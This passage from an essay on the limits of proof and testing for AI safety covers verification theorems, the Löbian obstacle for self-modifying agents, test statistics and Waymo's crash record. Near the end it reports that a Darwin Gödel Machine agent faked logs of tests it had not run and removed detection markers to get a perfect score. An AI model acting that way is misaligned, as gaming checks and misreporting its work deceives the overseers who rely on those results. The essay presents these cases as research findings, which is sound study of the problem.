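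Seshia and colleagues suggest a way to limit this damage. Designers should find assumptions that are sufficient for the specification to hold and that the system can monitor while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but designers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor. Seshia and colleagues had managed this only in simple cases. The braking robot is a difficult case because it can find out how well the floor grips only by braking hard, and by then it may be too late.

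### Which properties suit proof

These examples suggest that the less a property depends on the world, the better it suits proof. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the verification task as E, M ⊨ P, which means that the machine M has the property P in any environment that fits the description E. This is closely related to Jackson's rule. Engineers built M and can inspect it, but they have to find out by observation whether E is true, so a proof's conclusion about the world can be no more reliable than that evidence.

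The number of assumptions matters as well as their quality. If each assumption independently has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 95% with five assumptions and about 37% with 100. A theorem with 100 assumptions may be as certain as one with five, but it is much less likely to apply.

For the robot, the criterion gives an order:

| Property | What the proof has to assume |
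|---|---|
| The controller sends the brake command whenever the reported gap is too small | The computer executes the code correctly |
| The robot stops within v²/(2b) of the brake command | Also: the brakes work at once and the floor grips well enough |
| The robot is standing still whenever it touches something | Also: the sensors detect everything in the path, and nothing approaches faster than u |
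| The robot's work never harms anyone | Also: how people will behave, what else the robot might affect, and what counts as harm |

The last row differs from the one above it because a limit on speed covers everything that could run into the robot, but no comparable limit covers everything that could count as harm. For example, the robot might block a fire exit or carry an infection from one hospital ward to another.

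An agent's effects in the world can depend on other software as well as on physics. According to a commenter on an essay about the limits of formal verification, a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but it is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. The second proof is harder because it depends on all the other software the program might reach.

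The property in the top row still assumes that the hardware works, and an attacker may be able to make that assumption false. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A proof based on a circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance changes the protected cell. The robot's comparison could fail in the same way if an attacker changed the stored value of b.

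The criterion ranks properties by how well they suit proof, not by how much they matter. People want the properties in the bottom row of the table, and those in the top row are valuable mainly as a step towards them. Some machine properties are also very hard to prove, or even to state. A module that recognises pedestrians in camera images runs entirely inside the computer, but nobody can write an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Seshia and colleagues therefore advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, rather than insist on an exact specification for the module. In this case the world property is easier to state, but proving it still requires assumptions about the road and what the module detects.

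In January 2017, Steunebrink objected to a draft principle for AI research that would require a self-modifying AI system to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system", calling this approach "wrong and unsafe". If safety means that the system harms nobody, the requirement belongs in the bottom row of the table, and no developer of a general agent could meet it. The objection would not apply to a narrower rule that every new version must provably keep certain machine properties, such as the braking comparison.

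The organisers replaced the draft with a call for "strict safety and control measures", which did not satisfy Steunebrink either. Steunebrink thinks the most important thing is whether the AI comes to understand how its actions can lead, step by step, to a breach of its ethical constraints. This understanding depends heavily on the world, so by this criterion it is a poor candidate for proof.

### Proofs relative to a world model

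Some researchers are more ambitious about proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose building AGI so that it provably satisfies requirements set by people, and argue that nothing else can guarantee control. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a general framework with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
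- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

This framework uses Wing's formula but makes describing the environment a major engineering task. Its authors include Wing, Seshia and Russell, so researchers who had described the obstacles to modelling the environment evidently did not consider them insurmountable. The framework is consistent with the 2016 argument, because a proof relative to a world model does not require the full axioms of the world. The disagreement is over how good a model people can build, and for how much of the world.

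In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that the models will be good enough. Tegmark and Omohundro had described a future in which drones could not fly without proofs of safety. Dickson replies that we have no such proofs for any technology now used in the physical world. Nobody has proved, for example, that a DNA synthesis machine cannot be used to make smallpox or that a drone cannot crash.

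That is a good reason to doubt unconditional guarantees. It is a weaker objection to conditional ones, since Mitsch and colleagues proved collision avoidance for ground robots under stated assumptions. The lack of proofs for today's machines may also be due to how much work proofs used to take. In a comment under Dickson's essay, Omohundro accepts that few engineers use formal methods but says this will change. Engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. Omohundro also cites experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

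AI systems have since passed that level, which weakens Jilk's objection about the labour of redoing a proof after every change. But making proofs easier does not make their assumptions about the environment true. However good an AI system is at proving theorems, it cannot deduce from the robot's code how slippery a corridor is.

Dickson also writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro answers that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter objects that scientists cannot derive even how water freezes under pressure from those laws without relying on measurements of actual water. Omohundro may be right about the laws, but a world model must also describe the machine's situation, including facts that cannot be derived from the laws alone, such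 as whether someone has just mopped the corridor.

Some properties of a DNA synthesis machine are much easier to prove than others. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. By the criterion above, it would be more promising to prove that the machine refuses every order containing a sequence on a given list. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof would not protect against dangerous sequences they had missed. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, which is also a more tractable target.

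Another commenter asks whether Omohundro hopes to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro describes a different goal, which is to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Engineers would specify a class of adversaries and prove that none of them could, for example, extract a cryptographic key. The robot's proof has the same form, since it covers everything that moves no faster than u. The commenter replies that a hostile AGI could secretly build its own infrastructure, where the proofs would not apply. Omohundro agrees that this problem is potentially huge. Omohundro's long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is a very large assumption about the world.

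Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, published a reply to critics of Guaranteed Safe AI in 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was already funding the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and which started in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme aimed to develop tools for building world models and proofs, and to try them in particular domains such as energy networks. Restricting the domain is a sensible response to the 2016 argument, because power grid operators already have models they trust enough to run the grid. Success there would still provide little evidence about an agent that has to cope with environments nobody foresaw.

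People can take the danger seriously without demanding a complete guarantee of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but they say on their book's website that they are not asking anyone to wait for a proof of safety, which is "probably not possible even in principle". They accept that society should take justified risks, but they argue for a halt because they think disaster is likely at the present level of knowledge.

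## What do the theorems on undecidability and self-reference rule out?

Theorems in mathematical logic limit what can be proved about an agent, even by someone who has its complete source code and knows exactly how its surroundings behave. Some limit what any procedure can decide about programs in general, and others limit what a proof system can establish about itself. The theorems rule out much less than people sometimes claim when they cite them to show that nobody can prove an AI system safe.

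### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D, which takes the code of any program and works out whether that program would stop when given its own code. D then runs forever if that program would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

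Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not apply to facts about the code itself, such as its length.

The proof turns questions about stopping into questions about the property. Assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and, if that ever finishes, behaves exactly like q. If M stops, the new program has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could decide the property would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. (If the silent program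 has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

The same difficulty can arise for a robot's controller, even though it has to keep issuing commands. The braking robot could be programmed to use its spare computing time to check each even number above 2 in turn, and to drive into the nearest wall if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The robot's safety depends on whether the conjecture is true, so a procedure that could check every robot would have to settle this conjecture and every other question of the same form.

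### Jilk's theorem and its missing assumptions

Jilk applies Rice's theorem to agents. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives an input. A history is the record of all actions and inputs so far, and the agent is a map from histories to actions. G is the set of good histories. Jilk calls G viable if the empty history is good and if, for every good history and every possible next input, some action keeps the history good.

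Jilk proves that if G is viable and leaves out at least one history, no procedure can decide for every agent whether it always keeps good histories good. The proof uses viability to construct an agent that complies and a bad history to construct one that does not. Since some agents comply and others do not, Rice's theorem applies.

The construction of the compliant agent has a gap. An agent acts before it sees the next input, so it needs a single action that is good for every possible next input. Viability guarantees only that each next input has some good action, which may differ from input to input. Suppose that a robot and a pedestrian meet in a corridor, that both step to one side at the same moment, and that the history is good only if they choose different sides. Whatever the pedestrian does, one of the robot's two moves would have been right, so G is viable. But no agent can be certain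 of making that move, so no agent complies. The theorem as Jilk states it is therefore false for this G, because whether an agent complies can be decided by always answering no.

Jilk's paper defines a condition that would close the gap, but the theorem does not require it. The condition is that G is consequence-independent, meaning that the last input never affects whether a history is good.

The proof also needs a compliant agent that a program can implement, because Rice's theorem is about programs. Suppose the robot has to report in its nth cycle whether the nth program on a fixed list ever stops. Each cycle has one correct report, whatever the next input is, so G is viable and consequence-independent. But Turing's result means that no program can produce all the correct reports. Again, every agent we could build fails, so deciding compliance is easy.

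With both assumptions added, the theorem becomes:

*Let G contain the empty history but not every history. Suppose that some program computes, for every good history, an action that keeps it good whatever the next input is. Then no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the agent it implements always keeps good histories good.*

These mild assumptions hold for any viable, consequence-independent G that a program can recognise, because an agent can then try actions until it finds a good one. The rule "send the brake command whenever the reported gap is too small" meets them, so no procedure can check every possible controller against even this simple rule, although the robot whose last step is a fixed comparison provably follows it.

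### Designing agents that can be proved safe

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but developers don't need one. They can use a checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. This checker never accepts a program that violates the specification, but it rejects some that meet it. For example, it would reject the robot that checks even numbers unless somebody attached a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. That is a small loss, because nobody needs such a robot. Developers can write the programs they do need so that the proof is short.

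The loss is greater for agents that write other programs. Jilk points out that if an agent can create a successor, the rules have to separate good successors from bad ones, which no program can do in general. To avoid this problem, Jilk suggests requiring every successor to keep the same fixed check on its actions. The successor then needs the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings, and Jilk is unsure whether a program could always recognise which actions amount to installing the check.

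Real computers have finite memories, which removes the undecidability. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. A checker could in principle go through all the states, but at a billion per second this would take about 40 trillion years.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) writes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a program can decide whether a property holds for one fixed finite system, but that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It is then at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers know of no method that solves every case quickly.

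Developers can infer little from worst-case hardness about systems designed to be easy to check. For example, adding memory to the rest of the robot's program does not lengthen the proof about the braking comparison.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that undecidability returns if the guarantee has to cover every finite hardware configuration. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which too is about a procedure that works for every property. The theorem does not rule out proving one property for infinitely many machines, as Mitsch and colleagues did with their obstacle-avoidance theorem.

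### The Gödel machine

An agent that improves itself can make only the changes it can prove are good, so it does not need to decide whether every possible change is good. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such an agent in *Gödel Machines* (2003), more than a decade before he co-wrote the EXPAI paper. The agent's program has two main parts. The solver deals with the environment and can be any learning algorithm. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than keeping the current code.

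The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. When it finds a suitable proof, the machine runs the replacement program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for replacements. A proof that switching is better therefore accounts for every replacement the searcher might find later, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install the change.

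Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to forgo any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements might be provable. He replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. That is a fair answer about what is possible in principle, but it leaves open how long the search for a proof would take.

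The initial searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets 1/Kˡ of the time. If the right program needs f steps to produce its proof, the whole search is guaranteed to take at most about f × Kˡ steps. Schmidhuber treats Kˡ as a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the task. But with 20 instructions and a program 20 instructions long, Kˡ is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. Even if f were 1, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about three billion years to perform that many steps.

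This estimate helps explain why Steunebrink and colleagues thought the search would take too much computation. But it applies only to a blind search. Today's AI provers learn which steps are promising, so the estimate does not show that finding useful proofs about code is hopeless.

Bas Steunebrink tried to build a Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he described a system that could interrupt itself for inspection about 50 million times a second. He had not finished the harder task of describing the system's own operation in a form it could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He was also working on AERA at the time, which he described as hedging his bets. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) also rewrites its own code but relies on tests instead of proofs.

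### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any consistent proof system T that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if T can prove A itself. When A is the false statement 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that T cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then A". Logicians know how to construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves "if T proves A, then A". T can then reason as follows:

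1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. L and "T proves L" together imply A. So if T proves L, then T proves A.
3. By the assumption, if T proves A, then A. So if T proves L, then A.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. T can verify that it has proved L, so step 3 gives A.

The theorem causes trouble for an agent that wants to hand over to a successor. Suppose the agent acts only if T proves that the action will lead to a good outcome, and it considers building a faster successor with the same rule and the same T. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, another interview from 2013, Fallenstein explains that this seems safe because the successor will do only what it has proved to be good, so whatever it does will be good.

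To conclude that its successor's actions are good, an agent that reasons in a formal theory T has to go from "T proves that action b is good" to "b is good". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step valid only for actions that it can already prove are good. The agent would therefore have to find its own proof for every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

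*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises a result from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on self-modifying AI, that an agent can prove its successor's proof system is consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. For example, a system T₁₀ might have an axiom that whatever T₉ proves is true, T₉ might have the same axiom about T₈, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can justify a successor that uses T₉, but the chain ends after ten handovers.

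A designer who expected at most a billion handovers could start a billion levels up, since a short program can write out all the axioms. This would be inelegant, but it suggests the obstacle is most serious for chains of successors with no fixed limit on their length.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent does not always have to rely on its successor's proofs. If it can read the successor's code and prove that every command passes through the fixed braking comparison, it can conclude that the successor will brake when the reported gap is too small, whatever the successor proves or believes. Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because the argument does not use the premise that whatever T proves is true.

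Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, makes the related suggestion that the new agent be allowed to prove theorems but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The old agent could then ask for each proof and check it line by line. This also avoids the obstacle, but some proofs may be too long to check.

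To remove the need for checking, Weaver adds a term to the proof system. A sentence is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". This one-way inference lets the system prove that all its theorems are assertible while avoiding the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if a proof of A would permit an action, a proof that A is assertible also permits it. An agent can now act when it learns that its assistant has proved A.

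The drawback is that the agent acts on a weaker statement than before. Weaver limits the risk by proving that, if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system cannot prove any false arithmetic statement assertible.

Successors that act for themselves are harder to handle. In Weaver's scheme, the first agent must prove "it is assertible that it is assertible that … the goal is achieved", with "it is assertible that" repeated a certain number of times. Each successor needs one repetition fewer. An endless chain of successors would need this number to fall by one forever, but an ordinary whole number would reach zero. Weaver therefore adds symbols for non-standard numbers, which is consistent because any finite part of the chain could hold for ordinary numbers. Weaver doubts that the problem as posed has a more standard solution.

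Letting agents trust themselves without restriction would create a different problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls it the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button is pressed, it has no need to press it today. Tomorrow's version can reason the same way about the day after. Every version has an apparently valid reason to wait, so none of them presses the button.

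For *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind who has worked on a design that separates a suggester from a verifier. The suggester, which can be arbitrarily complicated, proposes an action with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fixed default. The verifier is a small program that checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. This works well for single actions. But if the suggestion is to install a successor with its own verifier, the proof has to show that whatever the new verifier accepts is good, and Löb's theorem applies again.

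The obstacle also affects logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. It presents two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Agents that reason under uncertainty

Fallenstein argued in the MIRI interview that these results might matter outside logic, even though no practical agent will insist on a proof before every action. One reason is that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, which includes Turing's, and similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities.

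The other reason is that errors accumulate. For an agent that rewrites itself a billion times to have a 99% chance of keeping its goals, the average risk per rewrite must be no more than about one in 100 billion. Fallenstein argued that nobody could test an early rewrite under the conditions the agent would face once it was vastly more capable, and that formal proof is the only known way to become that confident without such tests. On this view, the agent would use proofs to reason about how its own code would run on ideal hardware, and probabilities for everything else.

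Later work weakens the first reason. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would keep their properties from one version to the next. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies estimates that can change as new arguments come in, and also suggests that a reasoner using such estimates could plausibly trust itself. Such a reasoner can treat "there is an argument for A" as evidence for A and withdraw the conclusion later.

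An EXPAI agent is closer to these reasoners than to a Gödel machine. It never has to prove that its learning is sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Accumulated errors are still a concern, because a trial of a dozen predictions cannot show that a change's risk is as low as one in 100 billion. The requirement is looser for reversible changes, since a bad granule that the agent deletes in time does not count as a permanent loss. Fallenstein's figure remains relevant for changes that do lasting harm before anyone notices, or that damage the agent's ability to reverse them.

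### Impossibility claims from 2026

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to agents that change themselves through an update rule, which turns each program into a new one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof treats keeping the same safety status as a property of programs and applies Rice's theorem to it.

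The theorem assumes that an update always turns two programs with the same behaviour into programs with the same behaviour. Many real updates do not meet this condition, because they depend on how the code is written or on what the agent has stored. The theorem also assumes that the update turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a developer would try to avoid such update rules. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if the agent may make only a small set of permitted changes, but thinks the agent would then give up some capacity for self-improvement.

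The paper also makes the stronger claim that no procedure can decide whether a program known to be safe now will be safe after the update. This does not follow. In the paper's own example, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the updated program can give an output only for the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always answers "unsafe" is correct for all of them.

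The stronger conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose a safe robot may send signals 0 and 2 but never signal 1, which makes the robot accelerate. If an update changes every 2 into a 1, a safe robot stays safe only if it would never have sent signal 2 without the update, and no procedure can decide that for every robot. This is a practical reason to avoid updates that change what existing signals do.

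Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. The braking robot is a counterexample to the first claim, because the proof about its last step remains valid however much it learns. However, that proof covers only one property of the machine.

The paper also covers verifiers that look only at a finite sample of a system's behaviour. For any such verifier that approves whenever the sample looks right, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that behaves well on the sample and badly everywhere else. This result is correct and important for testing. The paper then claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time has this weakness, but that overlooks verifiers that read the code.

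*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to generality instead of safety. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. It then argues that no program, including an agent that tries to certify itself, can certify every agent that meets the definition and no others. This is a problem for a plan that requires an agent to confirm after each change that it is still fully general, but not for a plan that requires only a proof of some narrower property.

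Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, asks which solutions a self-improving agent can get a fixed checker to accept. Lu distinguishes finding acceptable solutions faster from becoming able to produce solutions the agent could not produce before. In one experiment, an agent repairs small logic programs with eight inputs and seven gates. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR. The agent can produce 3⁴ = 81 different programs if it may change only the four gates next to the inputs, and 3⁷ = 2,187 if it may change all seven.

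When all seven gates could be changed, trying candidates blindly took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker, while an agent that remembered the counterexamples from earlier failures needed about 10. Both could reach the same 2,187 programs, so better search gave the agent no new abilities, but changing its permissions did. For example, if the top gate has to stay an AND, no search method can find a program that outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are. When the first four inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the program should output 1, but the second half of the circuit gives 0, so the AND gives 0 too.

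For safety, this suggests that developers can let an agent improve its search freely while they control its permissions and its checker. Lu proves a general version for agents that rewrite themselves within fixed limits. However they rewrite themselves, the tasks they can get accepted stay within a class set in advance. The result requires the checker to be sound for every version that the limits allow, and Lu notes that checking a new version's syntax does not establish this. In the experiment, the checker was exact because it tried all 256 combinations of inputs, but in practice coding agents often have to rely on incomplete test suites or another AI model as judge.

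Lu also works out how errors add up when an agent considers many new versions. If a judge wrongly accepts a particular bad version a quarter of the time, and the agent submits it three times, it has a 58% chance of being accepted at least once. Taking a majority vote of repeated checks reduces the risk quickly. If a single check wrongly accepts a bad version at most a third of the time, then by Lu's formula, 457 checks per version are enough to keep the total risk of accepting any bad version below 1% over a billion versions.

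This would meet Fallenstein's target without any proof about the versions, but only if the errors in repeated checks of the same version are independent. If an AI judge accepts a bad version because it misinterprets the code, it will probably make the same mistake each time, so 457 checks would give little more protection than one.

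## How much safety can testing and teaching establish?

In the wet-floor example, a granule gained influence over the robot's braking after 12 correct predictions in a row. Suppose the granule is wrong with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of n correct predictions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. For 12 predictions, (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.22, so the granule could still be wrong more than one time in five.

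For longer runs the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It falls to 1% after 300 trials without a failure and to 0.1% after 3,000.

### Ruling out rare failures

Testing may be good enough for a delivery robot whose worst accident is a bruised shin. If one bad stop in 10,000 is acceptable, 30,000 stops without a bad one are enough to show that the robot meets that standard, and a few dozen robots could make them in a week.

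Statistical testing becomes impractical when a failure could bring down an aircraft. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies day and night would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical testing cannot feasibly show that software has a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.

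They also looked at two shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these models also need far too much testing to establish such low failure rates. The other is redundancy. If two teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the two teams may well mishandle the same difficult input. To confirm independence by experiment, testers would have to run the pair for billions of hours, which the shortcut was meant to avoid. Lu's repeated checks by an AI judge also depend on the assumption of independence.

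Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a system is to keep running after a test without failures. Suppose that before the test, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of getting through the next year without failing. For a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, it must first run for 990 hours without failing. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers designed the system.

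All these figures assume the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose one stop in 100 is on a wet floor. A robot that has made 3,000 clean stops has an overall bound of 0.1%, but only about 30 of those stops were on wet floors, so the bound for wet floors is about 10%. If the owner starts mopping every day, the 10% matters more than the 0.1%.

The figures also assume that the system stays the same, but an EXPAI agent changes whenever it adds or deletes a granule. Strictly speaking, each such change resets the count to zero. That is too severe for a small change that affects only one kind of task, but then someone has to judge how much of the old record still applies, because the statistics can't determine it.

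### What Waymo's record measures

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the longest records of any machine that learns. By Waymo's count, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people did, counting only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police.

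Experience is a good way to measure rates of injury crashes. Human drivers would have had hundreds of them over the same distance, so luck cannot explain a difference of 82%. Deaths are harder to measure because they are rarer. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, which makes about three deaths over Waymo's distance. A driver of average safety would have a 4% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would only just show that the cars were better than average at avoiding them.

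An average can also hide a local problem. The institute's study covered 50 million miles in four cities, but Austin was an exception to the overall result, as Lewinsky points out in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

The problem that led to Waymo's suspension from freeways did not appear in the crash figures. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to the company, but they could have, since people work in construction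 zones.

After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The department says the cars kept entering construction zones. The millions of miles driven before the changes could not show whether the changes had worked. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

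In one way, though, the episode supports the experience-based approach. People noticed a weakness before it hurt anyone and withdrew the permission it affected, while the cars kept driving on city streets, where their record was better. Test Theory calls for such decisions. The difficulty is that they rely on the warning coming before the accident.

### Agents that improve by passing tests

A self-improving agent can also use tests to choose which changes to keep. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. A new tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. They therefore replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with scores on programming tests.

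Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never change.

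After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system also did better than a version in which the agent making the changes never improved and one that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive.

Some of a gain like this may be luck, because the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose 80 agents would each solve 20% of problems in the long run, and each takes a test of 200 problems. The highest score will be about 27%, although no agent is better than the others. This effect is too small to explain a rise to 50%, but it would matter a great deal in a safety test where versions differ by one or two percentage points.

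The more serious weakness is that the agent can improve its score without improving in the way the testers wanted. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. For example, it sometimes faked a log of tests it had not run. The researchers put markers in the record of genuine tool use, and a scoring program used these markers to detect false claims. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, although its instructions were to leave the markers alone. The researchers found out because the archive had kept every change for them to read.

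This change counted as an improvement under the rule that decides which changes to keep. An EXPAI agent would also have rated it well if its ratings had come from the same scoring program. Placing the markers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach would have prevented this trick, but it would not help with a test that measures the wrong thing.

Other researchers have since extended the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the self-modification procedure editable as well. This removes one of the fixed parts that people could otherwise have inspected once and then relied on.

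A fixed test also limits how far an agent can improve. Once every new version passes, the test no longer separates better versions from worse ones. Doctoral student Alex Iacob says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator improves along with the agent. The evaluator stays fixed between set points so that scores remain comparable. At each set point, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if the new one does better on examples whose correct answers people already trust. After a replacement, the system discards the old evaluator's scores.

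In the experiments, AI graders that had evolved in this way to check mathematical proofs were 9% more accurate on examples with known answers. AI writers of scientific papers had 1.78 to 1.86 times the acceptance rate, although the judges were also AI systems. The researchers call the work preliminary.

The trusted examples are crucial for safety. People can collect mathematical proofs with known flaws, but it is much harder to collect examples of every kind of dangerous behaviour, particularly by an agent more capable than any they have seen. An evaluator could get better at recognising the dangers in the collection and still miss others.

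### Do lessons carry over to new situations?

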